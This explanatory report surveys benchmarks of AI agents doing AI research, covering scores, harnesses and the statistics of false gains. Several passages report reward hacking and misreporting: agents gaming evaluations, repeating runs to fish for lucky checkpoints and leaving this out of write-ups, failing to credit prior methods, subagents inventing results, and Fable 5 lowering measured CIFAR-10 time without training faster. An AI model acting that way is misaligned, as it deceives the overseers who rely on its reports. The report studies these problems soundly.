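The harness made a large difference. In four six-hour runs per task, GPT-5 beat the published result 9.4% of the time with a general-purpose harness adapted from RE-Bench and 33.9% of the time with ARG, a harness that Moukpe and colleagues designed. ARG explores a tree of possible solutions, keeps the promising branches and analyses failed attempts before trying again. With two 12-hour runs per task, GPT-5 with ARG succeeded in 49.0% of runs, which suggests that many of the shorter runs ended too soon.

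Agents in the general-purpose harness gamed the evaluation in up to 47.9% of runs, depending on the model and the time allowed. The benchmark checks for signs of gaming such as a fixed number returned in place of a measurement, or training logs without evidence of real training. These checks found no gaming in the runs that used ARG. A better search may reduce cheating by giving the agent more legitimate ways to make progress, and AIDE²'s rewritten harness also reduced reward hacking. But Moukpe and colleagues did not measure how often their checks miss gaming or flag legitimate work, and they tested only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which several newer generations have replaced.

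The two harnesses differ in many ways, so DeltaML-Bench cannot show which feature of ARG helped. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran a more controlled comparison by giving six research agents the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, so the agents differed only in how they chose what to try next. Each agent had 100 steps on each of 18 tasks and repeated every task three times.

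The AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of solutions in several stages, had the highest average improvement at 0.193, where 1 is the full range of a task's measure. Autoresearch, which simply keeps an edit if it improves the score, reached 0.192. The agent with the most theoretically principled tree search came last.

Autoresearch did well on tasks where small edits often helped, but stalled where most edits failed. If only one edit in 200 would improve the current best version, the chance that 100 attempts find no improvement is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, and autoresearch then ends with the version it started from. A broader search can help, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive does. Zou and colleagues built a seventh agent that starts with the simple search and broadens it when progress stops, and it beat the other six. Because they designed it after studying those six, it still needs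 to be tested on new tasks.

Across the six agents, better final results correlated with early improvement and a consistent direction of search, but not with how many kinds of solution an agent tried or how many tokens it used.

MLS-Bench tests methods more directly, with 140 tasks in which the agent has to improve one component of a machine-learning system. Chi and colleagues report that, on MLS-Bench and similar benchmarks, agents are better at tuning and engineering than at inventing methods. They add that the MLS-Bench score still combines gains from a better learning algorithm with gains from running the same algorithm better.

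### AI4AI-Bench: changing how a model learns

Chi and colleagues designed AI4AI-Bench, published in August 2026, to separate those two kinds of gain. The agent's task is to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research repositories, which all use different types of algorithm.

The agent has four hours on one B300 GPU. It can edit anything in the repository, run its own experiments and check a quick stand-in score without limit. It submits only its source code, not weights or notes. The evaluator runs the code from scratch for up to 12 hours, then scores the last three saved versions of the model and uses the best score. The agent never sees this final test. The baseline is the repository's original code, run and scored in the same way.

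Researchers are in a similar position, because they can try an idea in minutes but need much longer to confirm it. The stand-in score can also mislead. In one task, the agent can test its model on a general set of mathematics problems, but the final test uses harder competition problems.

Each row below gives the best result among the 29 configurations that Chi and colleagues tested. The last column puts the ten measures on a common scale, where the repository's own algorithm scores 0.1.

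| Task | Measure | Original code | Best submission | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on programming problems | Share of attempts that pass | 0.127 | 0.138 | 0.11 |
| Reinforcement learning on the puzzle game Sokoban | Share of boards solved | 0.170 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Training a small model with guidance from another model | Accuracy on competition mathematics | 0.436 | 0.449 | 0.12 |
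| Training a model to judge answers | Accuracy (%) | 74.9 | 77.1 | 0.18 |
| Training on people's preferences | Share of prompts with all instructions followed | 0.424 | 0.622 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning for an image generator | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.71 |
| Making a model forget chosen facts | Balance of forgetting and usefulness | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| Training a generator of molecules | Prediction error (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.13 |
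| Averaging 72 image classifiers | Accuracy | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.14 |
| Removing 70% of a language model's weights | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.42 |

#### How the scale works

On the common scale, 0 stands for a model that has learned nothing about the task and 1 for the best value the measure could possibly take. For a result x that beats the baseline b, with an optimum x*, the score is

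0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ(b)) / (φ(x*) − φ(b)).

The function φ converts each measure to suitable units in which higher values are better. It leaves accuracy unchanged and maps a perplexity x to −ln x. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so the best possible value is 1.

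In the last task in the table, the original code leaves the language model with a perplexity of 53.4. One submission lowered it to 16.2:

ln 53.4 = 3.98, ln 16.2 = 2.79 and ln 1 = 0  
share of the distance covered = (3.98 − 2.79) / 3.98 = 0.30  
score = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37

Without the logarithm, the share would be (53.4 − 16.2) / (53.4 − 1) = 0.71. That would overstate the gain, because perplexity is easiest to reduce when it is very high.

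No real model could reach a perplexity of 1 on ordinary text, because it would have to predict every token with certainty. A score of 1 is also unattainable on several other tasks. Low scores on this scale therefore reflect both an unreachable optimum and the agents' weaknesses.

#### Results

Chi and colleagues tested six models at various levels of reasoning effort, and each configuration attempted each task once. The 290 scores averaged 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average at 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.191. In 124 attempts (43%), the agent made the repository worse or submitted nothing usable.

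The scores also differ widely between tasks, which the mean doesn't show. They average about 0.33 on Sokoban and on removing weights, but about 0.125 on the other eight tasks, which is close to the original code's 0.1.

A separate language model then sorted the edits in every submission except Kimi K3's. Some edits change only the run settings, such as the length, the learning rate or which saved version to keep. Others change how the model learns, by altering the loss, the update rule, the training signal or the data. Of the 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 (54%) changed only run settings. These scored 0.126 on average, while the 122 that changed how the model learns scored 0.226. Without Sokoban, the averages are 0.128 and 0.182.

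Stronger models change the learning procedure more often, and they might have scored higher anyway. But the same pattern held within four of the five models, so differences between models probably do not explain all of it.

Higher reasoning effort led agents to attempt more ambitious changes. Between the lowest and highest settings, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Agents at higher settings also ran more experiments and submitted working code more often. Of the 19 attempts that scored zero, 12 came from the two lowest settings. Some of these zeros came from simple mistakes, such as training for hours without saving the model in a usable form.

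#### What the best submissions did

The perfect scores on Sokoban came from replacing reinforcement learning with imitation. Agents generated many boards, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to copy those moves. This was a sensible approach to the task, but it works only for problems that a program can solve.

On the weight-removal task, the original method removes the weights once and does no further training. One agent added two rounds of training in which the smaller model learned to match the original, and the perplexity fell to just over 13. Its first attempt had scored 572, which the agent traced to a bug that overwrote the first layer's input, so the method evaluated that layer using data from the last one. The final version had an advantage over the baseline because it could spend hours training.

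A third agent sped up its experiments before looking for a better way to average the 72 image classifiers. It loaded all the weights into GPU memory, which cut the time to test one combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38 seconds. It could then compare five methods, and the best two gained about 1.5 points over a plain average on its own test.

All three submissions apply known techniques to a new problem. The image generator's high score may be less meaningful because the same program produces both its training reward and its final score, so the model could have learned to exploit that program instead of making better pictures. Chi and colleagues conclude that current agents mostly recover a competent standard method and seldom design anything better.

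### Singularity-Bench: building the whole system

Three months later, results on a second benchmark, *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), were much more favourable. Its six tasks cover the main stages of building an AI agent. The agent being tested starts from minimal code without internet access and has to build most of the system itself. The evaluator compares the result with established human-built software or a published training recipe on the same hardware.

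- **Pre-training:** train a language model from scratch, measured by perplexity on unseen text. The reference is the recipe for OLMo 2, an open model.
- **Mid-training:** train a small base model further so that it does as well as possible after a fixed round of reinforcement learning. The reference is a published data mixture called PRISM.
- **Post-training:** use reinforcement learning to turn a model into a coding agent, measured by the share of software tasks it solves. The reference is the Miles training framework.
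- **Inference:** write the program that serves a finished 320-billion-parameter model to users, measured by simulated income per GPU-hour. The reference is SGLang, a widely used serving program.
- **Harness:** build a harness for coding agents, measured by its results with three different models. The reference is Claude Code.
- **Cluster:** share 16 GPUs among 28 models, measured by how many requests finish and how promptly. The reference is Nvidia's Dynamo.

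The agent has 12 hours and four GB300 GPUs for each of the first four tasks, six hours and one GPU for the harness, and four hours for the cluster. Zhou and colleagues tested 11 agents, each combining one of seven models with Claude Code or Codex. They looked for ways to cheat the evaluation and added safeguards against those they found. The table shows the three best agents.

| Task | Human-built reference | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Opus 5 |
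|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 13.33 | 12.89 |
| Mid-training | 0.175 | 0.319 | 0.178 | 0.201 |
| Post-training | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.517 |
| Inference | $8.18 | $11.52 | $9.70 | $1.47 |
| Harness | 0.438 | 0.468 | 0.309 | 0.322 |
| Cluster | 0.460 | 0.510 | 0.392 | 0.318 |
| Index | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The index divides each score by the reference score and averages the six results. For perplexity the division is the other way round, and a failed task counts as zero. For Claude Opus 5.5, it is

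(1.11 + 1.82 + 0.99 + 1.41 + 1.07 + 1.11) / 6 = 1.25.

The other ten agents averaged 0.60. Opus 5.5's lead over the references comes mostly from the mid-training and inference tasks. It averaged 1.07 on the other four tasks.

#### How Opus 5.5 matched the references

In pre-training, Opus 5.5 used about half the computation of the OLMo 2 recipe and reached a lower perplexity. It first measured how fast the GPUs could train, then chose a model small enough to process plenty of text in the time available. It used the newer optimizer Muon and lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 40% of training, whereas the OLMo 2 recipe did so only over the last 1.3%.

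Opus 5.5's large lead over PRISM in mid-training depended partly on answer format, as many gains on PostTrainBench did. The fixed round of reinforcement learning was short and mostly taught the model how to present its answers. Opus 5.5 trained the model on complete chains of reasoning that ended in the format the evaluator required, while more than half of PRISM's training was on raw web pages and code. The other two agents in the table also scored above PRISM, but by margins that could easily be due to chance.

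On inference, Opus 5.5's program served 983 requests in the time SGLang served 705. Both produced text at almost the same typical speed, and the difference was mainly in waiting time. Opus 5.5's program reused earlier work on long conversations and prioritized requests that needed little new processing. Nine out of ten of its requests started getting an answer within half a second, compared with 12 seconds for SGLang.

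The harness result is much weaker evidence. Opus 5.5's harness did worse than Claude Code at writing GPU code and scored higher overall only because it fixed three of the six bugs, while Claude Code fixed two. One bug fix adds 0.067 points, so without the third fix the harness would have scored 0.401, below Claude Code's 0.438.

No agent beat the reference in post-training. Opus 5.5's model and Miles's model each solved 18 tasks that the other did not, so they tied.

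#### Why the other agents scored lower

Many of the weaker agents wrote reasonable code, but a mistake elsewhere in the system ruined their results. Six of the 11 serving programs scored zero. One, from Kimi K3 in Codex, handled the simulated traffic, but the model it served answered 74% of the mathematics questions correctly, below the required 88%. Another kept working on requests after the users had gone, so every request in the accuracy test timed out.

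In post-training, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex submitted a model after a single update and lost part of the trained weights when saving it. Other agents made updates so small that rounding erased them. In pre-training, MiniMax M3 in Codex wrote a malformed tool call after 53 minutes. The harness treated the malformed call as the end of the session, which stopped the training before it had saved anything.

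The choice of harness affected scores here too, but neither Claude Code nor Codex was better for every model. GLM 5.3 scored 0.66 in Claude Code and 0.37 in Codex, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.49 in Claude Code and 0.70 in Codex.

#### Number of runs and other limits

Zhou and colleagues report no repeats of their main tests, which used about 4,000 GPU-hours. They ran the inference task again at lower levels of reasoning effort, and the results varied widely. Opus 5.5 earned $11.07 at medium effort but $7.31 at the next level up, which was less than SGLang earned. Opus 5.5 ended its session early at each lower level, and the longer it worked, the more its program earned. GPT-6.1 Sol earned $9.70 at the highest level and between $1.55 and $6.29 at the others. An index built on single runs could change noticeably if someone repeated the tests.

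The references were also at a disadvantage because programs such as SGLang have to serve many models and users, while the agent could tailor its program to one model, one kind of traffic and one set of chips. The OLMo 2 and PRISM recipes were not tuned for these 12-hour tests either. Some of the paper's co-authors work at Nvidia and RadixArk, which develop Dynamo and Miles, so they were well placed to run those two references properly. Still, the results do not show how a team of engineers would have done with the same goal and 12 hours.

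Zhou and colleagues write that Opus 5.5 may have the skills needed to reach the singularity, by which they mean the point when agents can take full charge of AI development. They acknowledge that their tasks are much smaller than that would require. The agents trained models of about 1 to 30 billion parameters, and nobody used those models to build the next system.

### How both results can hold

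Much of the contrast between the average of 0.166 on AI4AI-Bench and the index of 1.25 on Singularity-Bench comes from their scales. AI4AI-Bench measures progress towards a perfect result, whereas Singularity-Bench measures the ratio to a reference. Under AI4AI-Bench's formula, Opus 5.5's improvement in pre-training perplexity on Singularity-Bench, from 14.17 to 12.77, would score only 0.135. Its results on the five tasks with a known maximum would average about 0.16. This average excludes inference because income has no natural limit.

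In its best configuration on AI4AI-Bench, Opus 5 averaged 0.288. Dividing its scores by those of the original code instead, as in Singularity-Bench, would give an average of 1.9. Two tasks, Sokoban and weight removal, account for most of that average, and the median ratio is only 1.08.

The earlier study, AI4AI-Bench, also did not include Opus 5.5. Its strongest model, Opus 5, scored 0.80 on Singularity-Bench, below the human-built references. Almost half of Opus 5.5's lead over Opus 5 on the index comes from the inference task, where Opus 5's program worked but scored very low. Agents on Singularity-Bench also had more time and computing power, usually 12 hours and four GPUs, compared with four hours and one GPU on AI4AI-Bench.

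The two benchmarks also involve different work. On Singularity-Bench, an agent can do very well by choosing good existing methods, making them run fast and checking that the whole system works. Opus 5.5's strongest results came from this kind of engineering. Muon, the reuse of earlier work on a conversation and the reinforcement learning method it adapted were all known techniques. On AI4AI-Bench, agents must find a better learning algorithm, and they made little progress on most tasks. Neither benchmark requires a method to be new. Tests of original research, such as InnovationEval, assess novelty.

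Singularity-Bench is therefore good evidence that the best agent can build small versions of the systems behind an AI model that perform about as well as established software. It is much weaker evidence that agents can find better ways for models to learn. Running Opus 5.5 on AI4AI-Bench would help show whether agents are still weak at this or the August results are already out of date.

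## Tests of original research

Original research involves choosing a question worth asking, a method for answering it and the evidence that would settle it. AI4AI-Bench and Singularity-Bench set the question and the evidence in advance by giving the agent a task and a score to raise. An agent can do well on such benchmarks without deciding what a result means.

Most tests of original research still fix some of these choices, usually the question. They also need something to compare the agent's work with. Some researchers hide a recent human discovery from the agent, while others ask experts to judge what the agent produces.

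### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can find a training technique as good as one that people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results.

The published technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method. While GRPO uses only scores, SDPO also shows the model feedback on a failed attempt, such as an error message, and trains it to give on its first try the answer it would give after seeing that feedback.

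Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access. Each had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop. Owen and Bye express the outcome as a share of the human gain:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

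On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. If the baseline had scored 50 and SDPO 60, for example, Sol's method would have scored 53.5. But the method made training much slower, and part of its gain came from something other than the method. Excluding that part and comparing at similar running times lowers the share to 15%, or a score of 51.5 in the example. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

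Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. This result may therefore understate what the underlying model could do.

When the two agents stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made them more likely to get a high score by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Owen and Bye conclude from the transcripts that both models recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only briefly and only for some measures, and Sol did not mention them.

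Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the new methods, and described those methods at length even though they had little effect. A research team would have to check every result itself, which would use up some of the time the agents were meant to save.

#### Models that already knew the method

By the time Epoch finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch could no longer use these models to test whether a model would discover the paper's idea independently, but it could see whether a model was able to use the idea after training on it.

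GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO or any other earlier work, although the model had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments and presented another change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score. Epoch also ran Fable 5 with the full text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

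### ResearchGym

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests agents on five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025. The agent receives each paper's repository with the data, baselines and scoring scripts, but without the paper's method. It has to invent a method and test it on one GPU in at most 24 hours. To check that the tasks were fair, Garikaparthi and colleagues put the original methods back and came close to the published scores.

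An agent running on GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It beat the baseline in only one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%, and on average it produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks. That run, on a task about explaining the predictions of time-series models, also beat the human method. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between their best and typical runs.

How much this gap matters depends on the money and work needed to find the good run. ResearchGym's budgets are roughly $10 to $20 per run, so 15 runs would cost $150 to $300 in model fees, a low price for a result that beats a prize-winning paper. A program can pick the best of the 15 because the task is scored, although a fresh test would have to confirm that the best run was not just lucky. Without a score, someone would have to read all 15 attempts and judge which one was sound.

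The models in these runs are several generations old, so the success rate is probably out of date. More time alone would not have helped them much, because progress levelled off after about nine hours.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions that no program can score, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents worked on these questions without seeing the papers, and the papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up or remember the answers. The graders had spent months on the same problem.

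One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data that a type of tabular model bases its predictions on.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU credits and full internet access, and it could check its remaining budgets at any time. It could also send drafts to a reviewing subagent and three outside AI reviewing tools. The human authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

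#### What the agents did well

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle they needed a person to resolve was a bug in OpenClaw. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

The authors found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones. Training a model on narrow harmful content can make it behave badly in general. The personas agent found that training only on the style of such content did not have this effect, a minor discovery that interested the authors.

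Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, in marked contrast to InnovationEval. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The contrast may be because InnovationEval's agents could raise a number by repeating runs, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such number, but the models and instructions also differed.

#### Why the authors rejected both papers

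| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The graders objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from them, and writing that was very hard to understand. The agents had tested good hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped the hypotheses when the tests failed. Because the agents started with their most ambitious ideas, they were left with the weakest ones.

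The tables agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no detector based on the model's internal workings could have an advantage, and wrote a paper about this negative result. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap". The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration. After five hours, it had some positive results from the first of three methods, and it never tried the other two.

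Feedback did not lead the agents to change direction. Over 15 rounds, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the same faults that the human graders did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to run a better experiment or start over. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient outside tool. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against trusting that tool on its own.

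The agents had the resources to start again. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

#### Whether the harness was to blame

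Two thirds of the collaborators thought a poor harness might explain a failed run. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget and spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little for larger experiments or writing. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, which was better than the artificial shifts the first agent had mostly used. But Kirgis and colleagues judged that its experiments were again too small and that it contributed nothing new.

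They also asked Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw set-up using logs from trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of them seemed to address the main problems. Neither a different harness nor an automatic rewrite removed the failures, though a better harness may still exist.

The grading also has weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results.

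### The strongest positive cases

The AI Scientist, developed by Sakana AI and academic partners, has come closest to automating the whole research process. It generates ideas, writes and runs the code, analyses the results, and writes and reviews its own paper. The first version started from a human-supplied code template, which the second version did not need. Anonymous reviewers at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference assessed three of the second version's papers. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

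This shows that an automated system can produce a paper that reviewers take seriously, but the standard was modest because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, about two of three ordinary submissions would have been accepted on average, compared with one of the AI Scientist's three. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that the system sometimes produces underdeveloped ideas and inaccurate citations.

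Another system, Intology's Zochi, passed a harder test when the main ACL conference accepted its paper in 2025. But people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the conference's reviewers.

Peer review is also a noisy measure. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed in a second round. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer could submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance with probability

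1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Sakana AI disclosed all three of its submissions, so this objection does not apply in that form. But one acceptance is still weak evidence of how often the system does good work.

Kirgis and colleagues summarise work by Wen and colleagues (2026) on Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, a group of agents that searched in parallel for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents outperformed human researchers in a limited comparison.

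Here people chose the question, the agents had to find the method, and a program scored each attempt by the trained model's performance. The agents could therefore try many methods and keep whatever worked. The result is strong evidence that agents can make progress on a research problem once someone has found a good way to measure progress, which is often a large part of the research.

### Are these studies too small?

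Two shadow evaluations are too few to establish a success rate. Agents that could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions would still fail on both of two randomly chosen questions a quarter of the time, and with a success rate of 75% they would fail on both about 6% of the time. ResearchGym has more runs, but one success in 15 is compatible with a true rate between 0.2% and 32%, assuming that every run had the same chance of success. InnovationEval compares agents with a single human paper, SDPO, which may have been unusually hard to match.

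Neither paper from the shadow evaluations was close to acceptance, and the logs show how each went wrong. The team spent over a hundred hours on those logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the researchers. ResearchGym's agents ran on different models and were graded by a program, but they had some of the same faults, including impatience, poor use of time and too much confidence in weak hypotheses. An unlucky choice of two questions probably would not produce this agreement.

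The studies therefore support the claim that the agents tested could not reliably carry out a whole research project. They are much weaker evidence of how often an agent might succeed, or of how well agents would handle questions easier than those of a top conference paper. The results may also soon be out of date. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have, and both teams plan to repeat their work.

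### Ideas or execution

For a given question, the chance of a successful project can be split into two factors:

P(success) = P(good idea) × P(good execution, given a good idea)

When an agent already has the right idea, the first factor is about 1, so the remaining failures come from execution. The later InnovationEval runs approximate this case. Knowing about SDPO seems to have helped Astra, which suggests that ideas are one limit, but no model matched the published result even when it knew the idea.

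The shadow evaluations support the same conclusion. Experts liked the agents' early hypotheses, and in both papers originality scored at least as high as quality. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had expected engineering to be easier to automate than generating ideas. They were right about engineering, but the agents had the most difficulty with a step between the two, because they could not tell whether a failed experiment had refuted an idea or only tested it badly. Fable 5.1 may have mistaken a bad test for a refutation when it abandoned SDPO, a method already known to work.

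Ideas can also look better before anyone tries them. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from a language model and some from other experts. Reviewers rated the model's ideas higher before they were carried out, but those ratings then fell further than the ratings of the experts' ideas, and the lead disappeared. Since people carried out both sets of ideas, the larger fall probably reflects weaknesses in the model's ideas themselves. The shadow graders' praise for early hypotheses may therefore have been too generous.

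Execution still looks like the tighter limit when someone else supplies the question, if execution includes judging what the experiments show. Much less is known about choosing the question, because most of these tests supply it. The best recent evidence comes from political economy, where Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also cite a broader analysis in which AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. If that holds in full projects, agents may soon abandon fewer good ideas after a bad test.

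## How a measured gain can be false

A bad test can make an agent drop a good idea or keep a useless one. A measured gain is false when the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not improve. The cause may be chance, repeated use of the same test, an evaluator that shares the agent's errors, or reward hacking. Rerunning the code or testing it on new tasks removes only some of these errors.

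| Cause | What raises the score | Does repeating the run help? | Do new test tasks help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | A lucky run | Yes | Yes |
| Reuse of the same test | Edits that suit only those tasks | No | Yes |
| Shared errors | Qualities that the evaluator wrongly rewards | No | Not if the same evaluator marks them |
| Reward hacking | A shortcut | Seldom | Only if the shortcut fails on them |

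### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose an agent tests 100 edits to a training script, and every edited script is exactly as good as the original. Scores range from 0 to 1, and each run adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The loop keeps the edit with the highest score, which is the one with the largest positive error.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, let Φ(z) be the probability that a single error is below z standard deviations. All 100 errors are below z with probability Φ(z)¹⁰⁰, which equals one half at z = 2.46. The average of the largest error is slightly higher, at 2.51 standard deviations, and

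2.51 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05.

The winning edit therefore looks about 0.05 better than it is.

A loop that accepts every new best score will also report a series of improvements. As *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* explains, the i-th score is the highest so far with probability 1/i. For the original script and 99 useless edits, the expected number of accepted edits is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

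AIDE² accepted seven, two and four rewrites in its three runs. Chance alone would produce roughly as many from 99 useless proposals per run, so these counts are weak evidence of progress. The final agent from the main run provides better evidence, because it also beat the starting agent on held-out benchmarks.

Averaging four runs per edit halves the standard deviation to 0.02/√4 = 0.01, so the best of 100 edits looks only 0.025 better than it is. This takes 400 runs instead of 100. If the agent is limited to 100 runs, it can test 25 edits four times each, and the best of them then looks about 0.02 better than it is.

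Retesting only the winning edit takes less compute. The new run's error played no part in the choice and averages zero, so if the edit has no real effect, its expected gain is also zero. One new score is still noisy, and the test works only if the agent doesn't use it to choose again. If the agent reruns its ten best edits and reports the highest new score, it is again selecting for luck.

Averaging also helps the loop pick better edits when some really are better than others. Suppose the edits' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.01. With one run per edit, only a fifth of the winner's apparent lead is real on average, and the loop gains 0.011. With four runs, half of the lead is real, and the loop gains 0.018. A fresh test would measure the winner's true quality but could not recover a better edit that the loop had already dropped.

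These calculations assume independent errors. When all edits are tested on the same questions, some of the luck they share cancels out, so the false gain may be smaller. An agent can also inflate the false gain on purpose, as InnovationEval's agents did by repeating almost identical runs.

### Using the same test again

Repeating a run does not correct for luck in the choice of test questions. If an agent sees that it failed three questions about dates, it may add a rule that corrects those three answers and helps with nothing else.

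Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that standard corrections for multiple comparisons do not cover self-improvement loops, in which earlier test results shape later candidates. These corrections account for choosing among several candidates and testing over many rounds, but they assume that the candidates do not depend on the test data.

To measure the effect, Sun and colleagues had a small language model improve a program that classifies types of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight edits. One version of the procedure kept the edit with the largest gain on 2,000 test examples, if that gain was positive. Over 30 runs, this version accepted about 390 edits, and 75 of them (19%) brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples.

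The final programs were nevertheless 7.04 points more accurate than the original on the separate examples, and the reused test overstated this gain by only 0.43 points. In this experiment, reusing the test made individual edits unreliable but had little effect on the overall result. It may do more harm when the test is small, as in the comparison with ELITE, where the Darwin Gödel Machine improved on its 60 search tasks but hardly at all on other benchmarks.

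### An evaluator that shares the agent's errors

New tasks do not help if the evaluator marks them with the same bias. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes a development judge with a systematic bias b, such as a preference for long answers, and a second judge that checks the final result. If the second judge shares a fraction λ of the bias, and its other errors average zero, the expected false gain is

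λ × (b for the final system − b for the starting system).

Suppose a search makes answers longer but no more accurate, and the extra length raises the first judge's score by 0.10. A second judge with λ = 0.6 will then measure a gain of 0.06, however many new questions it marks.

A judge from a different company may not be independent. The paper cites a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their hidden accuracy stayed the same. Judges from other model families also accepted the false answers. To estimate λ, researchers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the answers or a set of reliably labeled examples.

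### Real speed and gaming on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes. Programmers compete to train a network on it to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one A100 GPU. The record program, from the start-up Hiverge, takes 1.98 seconds. In 2026, researchers asked three models to improve it, giving each model five runs of up to 100 million tokens and no internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the program, but Claude Fable 5's best run cut the time to 1.828 seconds, a real gain of 7.6%.

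The main new idea was to train first on images shrunk to 24×24 pixels, then on 28×28, and finally on the full 32×32. This requires a slightly longer training schedule, but the early steps take much less time. The technique is common in similar contests on the larger ImageNet dataset, but no published CIFAR-10 record had used it. The other two models also came up with the idea but never tried it.

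Fable 5 also found ways to lower the measured time without training any faster:

- It prepared the training data before the clock started, although the original program did this work on the clock.
- It looked for unusually fast machines.
- It paused for 60 seconds before the timed section so that the GPU could recover from its power limit, which saved about 9 milliseconds.

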